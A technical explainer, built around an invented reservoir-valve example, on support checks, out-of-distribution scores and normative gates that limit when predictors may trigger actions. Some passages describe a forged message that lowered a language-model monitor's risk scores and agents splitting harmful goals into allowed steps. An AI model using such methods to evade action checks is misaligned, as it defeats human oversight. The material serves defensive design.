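# Support checks, out-of-distribution scores and normative gates: limiting when a learned predictor may trigger action

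## What a gate on a predictor decides

A predictor is a model that learns from past examples to forecast an outcome, such as a patient's survival, the position of a runway in a camera image, or tomorrow's water level in a reservoir. With many predictors, a person considers the forecast alongside whatever else they know and then decides what to do. Some organisations instead connect the forecast directly to an action, so that a value above or below some limit opens a valve or moves a robot without anyone making a further decision.

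A duty engineer may know things that the predictor's inputs leave out, and one who distrusts a forecast can telephone somebody upstream, wait an hour, or ignore it. Software that acts on the forecast has only its inputs to go on. A gate partly replaces the engineer's judgement. It is a check that must pass before a prediction may authorise an action. If it does not pass, the result is a refusal, and a fallback takes over, such as a safe default setting or a call to the engineer.

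The oldest method related to such a gate is the reject option, which lets a classifier return no answer. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, developed it at the Burroughs Corporation for machines that read worn or badly printed characters. The method either weights the consequences of each possible decision and minimises the expected loss, or fixes a rejection rate and minimises the remaining errors. An annotated bibliography, VisionBib's *General Character Recognition Issues*, lists the paper as the first to introduce rejection into classification. In 1970 Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections, and later authors often credit the expected-loss model to that second paper. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that the model's optimal strategy applies where the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes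 is known. Nobody who runs a learned predictor knows that distribution. The reject option also does not address whether an answer may trigger an action, which is what a gate decides.

### An invented example: the reservoir valve

This example and its numbers are invented. A water company owns a reservoir with a release valve. Opening the valve too far floods the land below, and opening it too little lets the reservoir overfill. The company has trained a predictor on six years of hourly records, about 52,600 in total. The predictor takes rainfall, soil moisture, water level and a proposed valve setting, and forecasts the water level 24 hours ahead. Software runs the predictor on several settings and picks the one that is forecast to keep the level within a safe band. The company wants the software to open the valve at night without waking anyone.

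Every predictor has a process model, the variables and relations it uses to represent how outcomes come about, whether an engineer specified them or the predictor learned them from data. In the reservoir case, the process model consists of the four inputs and their learned relations to the reservoir's later level. It does not represent upstream ground cover, although vegetation affects how much rain reaches the reservoir and how fast.

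### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

The company's first evidence will probably be an average error. Suppose the forecast is off by 2 cm in ordinary hours and by 80 cm in the 50 hours of the most violent storms. The average error over all 52,600 hours is then 2.07 cm. The storms raise the average by less than a millimetre, even though the valve matters most during those hours.

Better accuracy would in principle fix that problem, but not a second one, which arises because acting on a forecast changes the outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital trains a model to forecast six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate and reserves the treatment for patients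 with better forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients who would have gained most. These patients die even sooner, as forecast, and the model still separates long survivors from short ones at least as well as before.

The proof behind the example assumes one yes-or-no patient feature and a past in which doctors treated either everyone or no one. Even in this simple setting, one has to know the earlier policy to tell whether a rise in the model's ability to rank patients by outcome goes with harm or benefit. If the hospital favours patients with good forecasts, the rise goes with harm where doctors used to treat everyone and with benefit where they used to treat no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model whose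 probabilities match observed frequencies both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes, and so was useless for the decision.

Unlike that prognosis model, the reservoir predictor takes the proposed action as an input, so the software can compare forecasts for an open and a closed valve. This comparison helps only at water levels where the records include both actions. The company's engineers sensibly opened the valve when the water was high and kept it shut when the water was low, so the six years of records contain few examples of a closed valve at high water or an open valve at low water.

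### Three gates, all of which must pass

A support check tests whether a case, or a case paired with an action, lies within the support of the training data, which is the region where the data contain examples. An out-of-distribution (OOD) gate uses a score that rises as an input looks less like the training data, and it refuses the input if the score passes a threshold. A normative gate is a rule that limits which actions a prediction may trigger, whatever its confidence or scores.

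| Gate | Question | A refusal in the reservoir case |
|---|---|---|
| Support check | Do the training data cover this case together with this action? | The software proposes a wide opening at a low water level, which the engineers never tried. |
| OOD score with a threshold | How unfamiliar is this input? | A cloudburst on exceptionally dry soil pushes the score past the threshold. |
| Normative gate | May any prediction trigger this action by itself? | The company reserves a full opening for an engineer, however good the forecast. |

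Support concerns the data, which may not cover everything the designers intended. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the intended domain, while a rare sign may be inside it but appear in too few training images for the model to learn it.

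A support check can also detect unfamiliar inputs with almost no change in average accuracy. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) tests a gate on decision trees that gradually reduces a rule's influence as an input moves beyond the range of the training data. Across 30 datasets, mean accuracy was 82.00% without the gate and 81.99% with it, so a buyer could not have used accuracy to tell whether the gate was there. On seven datasets with inputs placed outside the training range, a measure of how well the tree separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs (50% is guessing, 100% is perfect) rose from 47% to 99%. This result applies to inputs outside the training range, but a new kind of case within that range could still pass the gate.

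Engineers of safety-critical systems sort their checks somewhat differently. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors of operating conditions, unfamiliar inputs and anomalous behaviour in the model itself, and applies the scheme to runway detection during landing. All three bear on whether the system is working under conditions in which its predictions can be relied on. The normative gate covers whether a good prediction would be enough to justify action, which these monitors leave open.

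The rule that combines the gates is short. Write *x* for the case (rainfall, soil moisture and water level) and *a* for the proposed valve setting. Let *S*(*x*, *a*) equal 1 if the support check passes, *D*(*x*) equal 1 if the OOD score does not exceed its threshold, and *N*(*a*) equal 1 if the normative gate allows the action; each equals 0 otherwise. The prediction may authorise the action only if

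*S*(*x*, *a*) × *D*(*x*) × *N*(*a*) = 1.

A zero from any gate blocks the action. A gate that returns no result, perhaps because the soil sensor has failed, also counts as a zero. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a rule of this form for AI agents and keeps the choice of action separate from the gates, which can only veto it. Similarly, the valve opens only if all three gates pass and the forecast favours opening it.

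An alternative is to combine the warning signals into one weighted total and refuse when the total is too high. A good result on one check can then offset a bad result on another. Zabolotnii cites a software vendor's introductory example, in which a filter quarantines a message if a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message with an 85% probability of being a request for login details gets through, because that probability adds only 0.38 to the sum.

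Zabolotnii compared the two rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. With the weights and threshold of the published example, the weighted total let through 56 of the 63 planted faults that called for a block, and all 24 that called for human review. But after tuning in hindsight, it agreed with the all-must-pass rule on every case. If the signals are yes-or-no and each occurs alone in at least one case, the two rules agree exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, so that any single warning is enough to refuse. The practical advantage of separate gates is that adjusting a weight cannot remove this property.

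Neither rule makes up for a missing check. On a further 124 cases, which a model from another vendor wrote blind, each rule let through 35 of the 79 planted faults.

### A score and a permission

Two of the three gates begin with a measurement, which is easy to overinterpret. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) studies monitors that score a robot's proposed movements before the robot carries them out. The method scores 600 recorded stretches of normal movement and sets the threshold at the 571st smallest score. A new proposal triggers the monitor if its score is above that threshold.

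A trigger thus means that a proposal ranks above roughly 95% of a sample of recorded movements. The calculation does not include what the robot might hit or what the damage would cost. For this reason, Or holds that a trigger is not by itself a decision to authorise or block an action, and that the absence of a trigger does not certify safety or authorise execution.

A threshold crossing counts as permission or refusal only under a rule that someone has adopted. In the reservoir case, the measurement is that tonight's input scores below the threshold. The company decided in advance that the valve may open on any such night. It could keep the same score and threshold but adopt a different rule, for instance that a low score only spares the engineer a second look at the forecast. Better measurement would not settle which rule to adopt, because the rules differ in how much risk the company accepts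 and who answers for it.

### False acceptance and false refusal

A gate can make two kinds of error. It makes a false acceptance when it passes a case whose prediction is wrong enough to matter, for example when the valve stays nearly shut because the forecast was 80 cm too low. A false refusal means stopping a case whose prediction was good enough, for example when the engineer has to get up at three in the morning to approve a setting that the software had right.

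Deciding whether a prediction is wrong enough to matter requires a numerical tolerance for error. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) defines the ideal rejector by such a tolerance, which is usually zero when the model assigns categories and above zero when it forecasts a quantity. The water company might set its tolerance at 20 cm, depending on the height of the dam and the state of the river below it.

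Both definitions refer to the prediction, not to how familiar the input was. Much of the research on OOD detection has instead judged monitors by whether they pick out unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) object in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this is only a stand-in for the real aim, which is to catch errors. Their example is an image classifier that was right on 93.7% of ordinary test pictures and on 80.4% after the researchers doubled the brightness. Refusing every brightened picture would discard about four correct answers for each error stopped, while accepting every ordinary picture would let through about 63 errors per thousand. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input resembles the training data.

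The support check and the OOD score are still useful stand-ins, since nobody knows tomorrow's water level when the decision is made. But a check that looks only at the input is limited in how well it can find errors. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that a rejector that shares no information with the predictor often performs below the best achievable level, because it cannot always use the predictor's mistakes.

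### Changes in the inputs and changes in the process

After deployment, conditions can depart from the records in ways that affect these gates very differently. Here *p*(*x*) is how often each kind of input occurs, and *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability of each outcome *y* given the input.

In a covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes and *p*(*y*|*x*) stays the same. For example, an unusually wet winter brings the reservoir more hours of heavy rain, but a given amount of rain on a given soil still raises the water as much as before. Hodge and colleagues give the case of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

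In a concept shift, *p*(*y*|*x*) changes, whether or not *p*(*x*) does. For example, a wildfire upstream could change the run-off, so that the same rain on equally moist soil leads to a different water level. Hodge and colleagues use the term only when *p*(*x*) stays fixed. They also describe a close parallel in systems that learn by acting, where a change in the friction of a car's tyres changes the result of the same action, and they class it as a gap in knowledge.

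The support check and the OOD score may catch a covariate shift because it changes the quantities they examine, but a concept shift may not change those quantities. The rain gauge, soil sensor and level gauge can all return familiar readings even when the relation between those readings and the next day's level has changed.

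## Choosing which actions a prediction may trigger, and what happens otherwise

A normative gate applies to the proposed action whatever the input, so it still works when a fire has changed the run-off but every gauge still reads normally. However, it restricts only the actions that somebody thought to list, so most of the work in writing one is compiling that list.

### Listing and sorting the actions

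The list should start with every kind of decision that has an effect outside the software. *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) recommends describing each one by its operation, context, target, scope and timing, and then attaching the conditions that must hold before it may go ahead. "Open the valve" is too coarse an entry, because a 10% opening and a full opening run the same motor, but the full opening can flood a road.

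The designer can then sort the listed actions by whether the company can undo them, who bears the loss if they are mistaken, how much harm an hour's delay would do, and whether a legal duty applies. Zabolotnii puts each action in one of three categories: the software may take it, a person must approve it first, or it is forbidden. The table applies these categories to the valve, with invented limits.

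| Proposed action | Can the company undo it? | Who bears a mistake? | Cost of an hour's delay | Legal duty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake the engineer | Yes | The engineer | High in a storm | None | Allowed |
| Set the valve between 5% and 40% | Mostly, by moving it back | Mainly the company, which loses water | Moderate in a storm | None | Allowed |
| Open it beyond 40% | No, once the water has left | People and land downstream | High in a storm | The company must warn residents | Engineer approves |
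| Close it below 5% | Partly | Fish and farms downstream | Low | The licence sets a minimum flow | Out of bounds |

A forecast can move the valve by itself only between 5% and 40%, where the company mostly loses stored water if the forecast is wrong. Above 40% the river floods and harms people who had no part in deciding to trust the forecast. A company may reasonably risk its own water at odds it would refuse if a neighbour's house were at stake.

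These considerations can conflict. A wide opening during a storm is irreversible, which is a reason to wait for an engineer, but it is also urgent. By sorting the list, the company can see where it most needs a good fallback, though this does not resolve the conflict.

A limit on single movements would also be easy to get around. Software that may add ten percentage points at a time could fully open the valve in ten steps, so the limits in the table apply to the valve's position instead. Two reservoirs on one river raise the same problem, because each could open to a permitted 40% and together they could flood the town below. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes a system of checks on AI agents' actions but acknowledges that it does not stop an agent from splitting a harmful goal into individually legitimate steps. The system also leaves the organisation to decide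 which actions count as high-risk. For the two reservoirs, the company would need a further limit on the combined flow.

### Actions that the law restricts

Legislators have already limited how predictions may trigger some actions. California's Senate Bill 947, approved by the governor on 30 September 2026 and effective from 1 July 2027, covers employers who use automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on such a system for these decisions. An employer who relies primarily on one must direct a person to corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, peer reviews or the employee's work. The employer may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

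The requirement to corroborate matters because a person can approve decisions without reviewing them, as when a manager approves forty dismissals an hour without opening a file. Under the California law, missing corroboration has the same effect as a finding that the output was wrong. In enforcement proceedings, once the other side has shown that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

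The bill's history shows how the list of actions determines when workers get protections. According to the amendments in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), earlier versions gave workers access to their data and a written notice after a "deactivation" (closing a gig worker's account, for example) as well as after discipline or dismissal. Legislators removed deactivation from those provisions, although the word remains in an enforcement clause.

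Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

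As adopted in 2024, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of their own tendency to rely too heavily on its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, but for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

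The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to delay these duties. The original general date for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

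The GDPR article and the California law are unlikely to affect the valve, because controlling it involves no decisions about individuals. The AI Act might affect it, because the Act's 2024 list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the water supply. A European water company should therefore find out whether its software counts as one. If it does, the duty engineer will need a way to override and stop the software, even at settings below 40%, where the company's own gate requires no approval.

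### When a good score offsets a failed check

Suppose the company also wants to check whether anyone is working in the river channel below the dam. It could make this check mandatory or include its result in a weighted total. In this invented case, the total has three parts, each scored between 0 and 1: the forecast's confidence (weight 0.4), the familiarity of the input (weight 0.3) and the evidence that the channel is clear (weight 0.3). The valve may open if the total reaches 0.6.

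Tonight the forecast is confident (0.95) and the input is familiar (0.90), but a repair crew is standing in the channel, so the third score is 0. The total is

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.38 + 0.27 + 0 = 0.65.

The software opens the valve while the crew is in the channel. If the check is mandatory, the zero blocks the opening regardless of the other two scores.

The two rules also differ when a check returns nothing. If the link to the crew register fails, the third score is missing, but the software still has to compute a total. It could drop the missing score and rescale the other weights, which gives 0.65 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.93. Opening the valve would then look much safer only because the information about the crew was lost. A mandatory check treats an unknown result as a failure, so the valve stays where it is.

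The company could instead raise the threshold to 0.75. The first two parts can contribute at most 0.7, so a zero on the third would always block the opening. This is close to the condition Zabolotnii derived for yes-or-no signals, under which any single warning must be enough to refuse. But these scores are graded, so if the evidence that the crew has gone home is half convincing, the third score is 0.5, the total is 0.80, and the valve opens.

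Lavi proves in general that a weighted total cannot replace a required condition. It constructs a case in which the condition fails but the other signals are high enough to reach the threshold by themselves. The proof assumes that they can reach it, but in the valve example the higher threshold prevents this. Lavi's answer, which seems right, is that a total with such a threshold effectively works as a mandatory check.

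### Facts that the predictor never sees

A mandatory check is only as reliable as the information it uses. Zabolotnii cites a research system in which a language model scores each action that an AI agent proposes, and any action that scores 3 or more out of 10 waits for a person. When the system's developers attacked it with a forged user message, the mean score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score fell below the threshold. The attack worked because the model computed the score from text that included the forged message.

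Salfeld-Nebgen proposes judging an agent's action on evidence from sources the agent does not control, without examining how the agent chose the action. The agent first declares the proposed action and receives a random identifier for that request. It then collects a signed statement from each of several independent services. For a software release, one service confirms that the tests passed, another that at least two people approved the code, and a third that a security scan found no serious weakness. Each signature covers the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse old evidence or alter it. A central program checks the signatures, applies a fixed rule, and refuses the action if anything is missing.

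For the valve, the independent sources might be the crew register, the river authority's gauge in the town, and the maintenance log for the valve motor, none of which the predictor uses. A fire service notice about burnt land upstream could be another. It would cover a change that the gauges do not show, but only if someone had thought to require the notice beforehand.

A signature shows who made a statement but not whether it is true. If a crew member forgets to sign in, the register can still produce a validly signed statement that the channel is empty. Salfeld-Nebgen also notes that collecting several statements for every action takes time and engineering effort that routine operations may not justify.

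A fact can also change between the check and the action. If the register shows an empty channel at 22:00 and the valve opens at 23:30, somebody could have walked in during those ninety minutes. Making the check expire after five minutes reduces this risk, but somebody could still enter within the five minutes. For facts that can change suddenly, Salfeld-Nebgen recommends a very short expiry or another check immediately before the action. The risk also continues after the valve opens, because the water keeps flowing for hours. The company would need to repeat the check for as long as the valve is open and decide what happens if somebody signs in during that time.

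Human approvals go out of date in the same way. In Zabolotnii's scheme, an approval applies only to the exact action, rules and evidence that the reviewer saw, and it lapses if any of them changes before the action. Zabolotnii wrote 18 short scenarios to test this. The full scheme reached the correct outcome under the policy in all 18, and a version that kept old approvals after circumstances changed did so in 13. The scenarios test whether the program follows its own policy. They don't measure how often stale approvals cause trouble in practice.

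### Reducing authority by degrees

A gate can block only the severe actions and leave the milder ones available. In *DeXposure-Claw*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a system for decentralised finance, in which programs called protocols lend and trade on public blockchains without a bank. A forecasting model predicts how exposed the protocols will be to one another in the coming weeks, and a language model turns the forecasts into tickets for a human supervisor. Each ticket proposes one of four actions, in rising order of severity: monitor, investigate, recommend reducing exposure, or start a contingency plan.

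If the data-health score is below 0.7, or the mean confidence of the active alerts is below 0.6, the system may issue only tickets to monitor or investigate. This is sensible because an unnecessary investigation takes some staff time, whereas an unnecessary call to reduce exposure could disturb a market.

The data-health score is the plain average of four checks, on freshness, missing values, network structure and discrepancies. As with any weighted total, high scores on some checks can offset a low score on another. Completely stale data could pass this gate, because a snapshot that scores 0 for freshness and 1 on the other three checks gets 0.75, which is above the threshold.

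Shu and colleagues judged the severe tickets by a false-intervention rate, the share of targeted protocols that were not among those with the largest losses four weeks later.

| Version and data | Gate | Rate with the gate off | Rate with the gate on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules write the tickets, clean data | Confidence | 42.9% | No interventions |
| Language model writes the tickets, clean data | Safety gate | 44.8% | 43.7% |
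| Severely degraded data | Data health | 54.1% | 40.0% |
| Extremely degraded data | Data health | 51.0% | No interventions |

On clean data, the gate made almost no difference to the language model's tickets. The model intervened in 17 of 29 weeks without the gate and 16 with it, and the uncertainty ranges for the two rates overlap almost entirely. On extremely degraded data, the gate stopped all 57 interventions. Roughly half of those had correct targets, so the improvement came from blocking every ticket rather than separating good tickets from bad. Blocking everything may still be the right policy when most of the data are missing.

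The confidence gate raises a further doubt. Shu and colleagues compute the confidence of an alert as

*C* = *DH* × 1/(1 + *V*) × 1/(1 + log(1 + *h*)),

where *DH* is the data-health score, *V* is the relative spread of the simulated forecasts and *h* is the number of weeks ahead. With perfect data, no spread and the shortest horizon of one week, a natural logarithm gives 1/(1 + 0.693), or 0.59. That is below the threshold of 0.6, so a gate built on this formula would block every severe ticket. It would explain why the fixed rules never intervened with the gate on, but not how the language model did so in 16 weeks. Either the software uses a different logarithm or it does not apply the gate to the language model's tickets as the formula implies. Anyone who adopts a threshold should first work out the highest score that a case can reach.

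The water company could grade the software's authority over the valve in a similar way. If one of its two rain gauges stops reporting, the software could still be allowed to wake the engineer and to move the valve between 5% and 20%, but no longer between 20% and 40%. To avoid the averaging problem, one failed gauge should be enough to impose this limit.

### The case against fixed rules

Fixed rules will sometimes block the best available action. At two in the morning, a forecast might correctly show that only a 70% opening will keep the water below the top of the dam, but the gate would hold the valve at 40% until the engineer answered the phone. Zabolotnii accepts that blocking an action whenever a check fails or its result is unknown can cause delayed care, denied service, downtime and unequal access to scarce reviewers.

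Adding mandatory checks increases the share of good cases that are wrongly refused. If each check wrongly refuses 2% of good cases and the errors are independent, three checks together refuse about 6% and ten refuse about 18%. In Zabolotnii's test on constructed coding cases, the gates refused only 2 of 87 harmless actions. But the study did not measure how refusals affected waiting times or queues, and constructed cases cannot show how common refusals would be in ordinary use.

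The engineer should decide on exceptions to the 40% limit, because this keeps some judgement in the system that does not come from the predictor's data. If a confident enough forecast could lift the limit, the limit would not protect against forecasts that are confident but wrong. The predictor may be as confident after the fire as it was before. The company can also review its refusals every month and widen a limit that has blocked too many good openings, which is better than doing so during a storm.

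This reply is convincing if an engineer can answer in time. If nobody can, the rule replaces the risk of a bad opening with the risk of a late one, and the company has to compare the two in advance. The loss from a refusal, which is also used in the formula for setting a threshold, depends almost entirely on what happens after it.

### What happens after a refusal

Lavi treats a refusal as a controlled outcome rather than a system error. The software can defer the action, refer it to a person or request more information. A designer can also add a safe default, a setting the software adopts without consulting the predictor.

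Each fallback suits different conditions. Delay works if the situation is stable and better information is coming, for example when a new gauge reading is due in ten minutes. Referral works if a competent person can respond before the harm occurs. A safe default is necessary when neither delay nor referral would work, and it requires someone to have identified a setting that is tolerable in nearly all cases.

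Stopping has consequences, even though it is the obvious default for many machines. A warehouse robot that stands still blocks an aisle, and a valve left at 10% in a storm lets the reservoir fill. Keeping the valve there is a decision about the water level, just as opening it to 40% would be. "No change" therefore belongs on the list of actions, with its own entries for who bears the loss and what harm delay causes.

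If the water is *H* centimetres below the top of the dam and rising by *r* centimetres an hour, the company can estimate the time available for a referral as *H*/*r* hours. When the water is 60 cm below the top and rising by 20 cm an hour, that is three hours. Suppose the engineer needs 15 minutes to answer and 15 to study the case, and the valve then needs 30 minutes to slow the rise. Referral takes an hour in total, which leaves two hours to spare. If the water is rising by 60 cm an hour instead, there is no time to spare, and the software should apply the default before it calls the engineer.

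### A gate that took over the process

A gate and its fallback can interact badly over a long run of decisions. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, studied this in a simulated distillation column, which separates a mixture of two liquids by boiling. Every five minutes, a language model proposed purity targets for the two products, and ordinary controllers adjusted the flows. For each proposal, the gate copied the simulated plant, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead and checked it against nine safety limits. If the copy broke a limit, the gate blocked the proposal and reinstated the last targets it had accepted.

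At the column's normal operating point, Rosenthal ran five scenarios ten times each, with twelve proposals in each run. The gate blocked nothing in two scenarios and 110 of 120 proposals in each of the other three. In those three, the first proposal in each run passed, every later one failed, and the software restored the first target each time. After the first proposal, the column behaved identically in all ten runs of each scenario, whatever the language model proposed.

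Most of these blocks occurred because the plant's required purity for one product, 0.99, was also its upper safety limit. After a disturbance, the controllers settled at most 0.00063 above that limit, which was enough to fail the check. Such blocks had little to do with dangerous proposals, and they accounted for 534 of the 590 in the whole study. In 221 blocks, the gate rejected the required purity and then reinstated the same value.

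The column often ran better as a result. In 318 blocks, the language model proposed something other than the required purity, and the gate restored it. After a 20% fall in the feed, the median control error was 0.061 with the gate and 0.198 without it. An operator who watched only the error would have thought the gated agent was performing well, even though it had stopped affecting the process. Counting refusals as well as errors would have shown this on the first day.

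Rosenthal's fallback had two other weaknesses. At a second operating point, all 50 runs ended at the first proposal because the gate rejected it and there was no earlier target to fall back on. At a third point, the language model tended to follow the plant as it drifted instead of holding the required purity. Each early step was small enough to pass the gate, so by the time the gate blocked one, the last accepted target had drifted too. In the scenario with the worst drift, the gate reduced the median error from 6.40 to 0.49, but no run returned to the required purity within the hour. In a separate test, adding one line to the model's instructions removed the drift in all ten runs.

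Rosenthal suggests setting the target slightly inside the safety limit but did not test this. The evidence comes from one simulated column and mainly one language model, so the proportions may not carry over to other plants. The causes are quite general, though, since any organisation can set its normal target at a limit or let its fallback inherit the predictor's earlier choices.

### Many refusals at once

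Referrals can overwhelm the person who handles them if many arrive at once, even when the average load is usually manageable. Suppose the water company has twelve reservoirs and one duty engineer, and on an ordinary night the gates refer a single case, which takes her 15 minutes. Then a storm unlike any in the records crosses the whole region. All twelve inputs become unfamiliar within a few minutes, so the gates refer twelve cases, which take her three hours to work through. If each reservoir has two hours before it overtops, she settles the last four cases too late.

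An average refusal rate hides this because refusals are not independent. The company should size its rota for the worst hour it can plausibly expect and order the queue by time remaining, not time of arrival. Zabolotnii goes further and makes reviewer availability a separate gate. Referral counts as an option only if a qualified person can finish the review before the deadline. Otherwise the system must hold a safe state or stop, and it may never treat silence as approval. In the 18 scenarios, a version that assumed a reviewer was always available got two outcomes wrong.

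People also make more mistakes under pressure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gates refer 40 cases in a season and that the software would have chosen badly in 10 of them. An engineer with 15 minutes for each case might choose badly in 4. With only three minutes, she might choose badly in 12, which would be worse than leaving the cases to the software. The company can tell which situation it is in only if it records her decisions and compares them with what the water did, as it should for the software.

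### A fallback for the valve

The company set the valve from a simple table of water levels before it had a predictor, and that table makes a good default. After a refusal, the software leaves the valve where it is if the water is more than two metres below the top of the dam, at which point the reservoir still has room for a mistake. It opens the valve to at least 20% if the water is between one and two metres below the top, and to at least 40% if it is closer. Both minimum openings are within the normative gate's limits. They depend on the measured level and not on the last setting that the gates accepted, so they cannot drift with the predictor and are available at the first refusal.

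The software calls the engineer at the same time and gives her the reason for the refusal and the estimated time remaining. If she does not answer within ten minutes, it calls a second engineer while the valve stays at its default setting. Only an engineer can move the valve beyond 40%.

The default is an action, so the check on the river channel has to apply to it too. If people may be in the channel, opening the valve could drown them, but not opening it could let the dam overtop. The company might decide to sound a siren first and open the valve ten minutes later, unless somebody on site stops it. If the level gauge has failed, the table has no input, so the plan has to include sending someone to the dam.

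A default of this kind still works after the wildfire because it responds to water that has already reached the reservoir, regardless of how the fire has changed the land upstream. It acts later than software following an accurate forecast would. It also takes over only after a refusal, so if all three gates pass a forecast that the fire has made wrong, the software follows that forecast.

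## Checking whether the training data cover the case and the action

The normative gate allows the software to move the valve between 5% and 40%. Within those limits, the support check tests whether the six years of records contain conditions like tonight's, and whether the engineers ever tried the proposed setting under such conditions.

### Ranges and the combinations they miss

The simplest check stores the lowest and highest recorded value of each input and rejects any case outside those limits. It is easy to understand and catches gross faults, such as a soil sensor that reports 300% moisture. But it treats each input separately, so it misses combinations that never occurred in the records. Suppose the records contain 60 hours with more than 10 mm of rain and 4,000 hours with soil moisture below 15%, but no hour with both, because the heavy rain fell in autumn and winter and the soil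 dried out in summer. The check would accept a July night with 12 mm of rain an hour and soil moisture of 14%, since both values are well within their ranges, even though the predictor has no example of how heavy rain runs off dry ground.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. If the company divides each of the predictor's four inputs into ten bands, there are 10,000 combinations for about 52,600 recorded hours, an average of about five hours per combination. Most of the hours are dry and uneventful, so they fall into a few combinations and leave many others empty. With two more inputs there would be a million combinations.

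Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, found gaps of this kind in hospital records. One sample included pregnant patients and veterans but no pregnant veterans. They also compared several ways of finding the region where two groups overlap, using data on people inside and outside an American job-training trial. Intersecting the two groups' ranges gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy inside and outside the true region) of 0.75. A method that compared each person with the most similar people in the data reached 0.90.

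### Distance to the nearest records

A neighbour-based check measures how far a new case lies from the most similar training examples. *COMPASS* (Lahiry, Banday and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a system that recommends settings for supercomputer jobs, such as the number of processors. The system searches for settings that a learned model predicts will perform well, so it can easily find settings unlike any that people have used.

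For each suggestion *x*, the system calculates *d*(*x*), the mean distance to the 20 nearest training examples. It does the same for every case *v* in a held-out set and then ranks the suggestion:

*R*(*x*) = the share of held-out cases with *d*(*v*) ≤ *d*(*x*).

A suggestion with a rank above 0.99 gets the label "unsupported". For the others, the system trains five models on slightly altered versions of the data and ranks the spread of their predictions in the same way. A suggestion then gets the label "caution" if either rank is above 0.95, and "trusted" if neither is. The labels are advice to the user and do not authorise anything.

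In the reservoir example, holding out a fifth of the records would give 10,520 hours. If 10,200 of those hours are at least as close to their neighbours as tonight's case is to its own, tonight's rank is 0.97 and the label is "caution".

An operator could easily mistake such a rank for a score where higher is better, when a high rank means the suggestion is far from the training data. Lahiry and colleagues show a suggestion with a rank of 0.91, and the accompanying explanation describes it as closer to the training data than many held-out cases. But by their own formula, 91% of the held-out cases were at least as close, which puts the suggestion in the tenth farthest from the training data.

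There is only weak evidence that the labels indicate how accurate a prediction is. Lahiry and colleagues compared 185 predicted running times with measured ones and found an average error of 13.31%. Elsewhere they report an error of about 7% for trusted configurations. If both figures are right, trusted predictions were more accurate than average, but they do not report the hardware results separately for each label.

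When a region has no support, the system can also suggest which settings to run to fill the gap. A bad trial on a supercomputer wastes some computing time, but the water company cannot open the valve fully in a storm just to collect data, so some of its gaps will remain.

The action needs a separate check, because a distance that combines the case and the action can stay small when the weather is familiar but the action is new. Suppose the software considers a 70% valve opening in heavy rain, and in the 20 most similar hours the valve was about 40% open. If recorded valve settings have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and the check scales each variable by its standard deviation, the 30-point gap adds only 1.2 units of distance. Unusual weather can easily put a recorded hour that far from its neighbours. If 2% of the held-out hours are farther from their neighbours than this proposal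 is, the proposal ranks 0.98 and is not labelled "unsupported", even though nobody has tried an opening close to 70% in such weather.

### Coverage of the action

Researchers who estimate the effects of treatments from past records have a condition for this, called overlap or positivity. If every patient of a certain kind received the same drug, the records cannot show what another drug would have done for them. Overlap requires each action under comparison to have had at least a minimum probability in comparable cases. If *p*(*a*|*x*) is the probability that the engineers chose action *a* in case *x*, the condition is

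*p*(*a*|*x*) > *ε*

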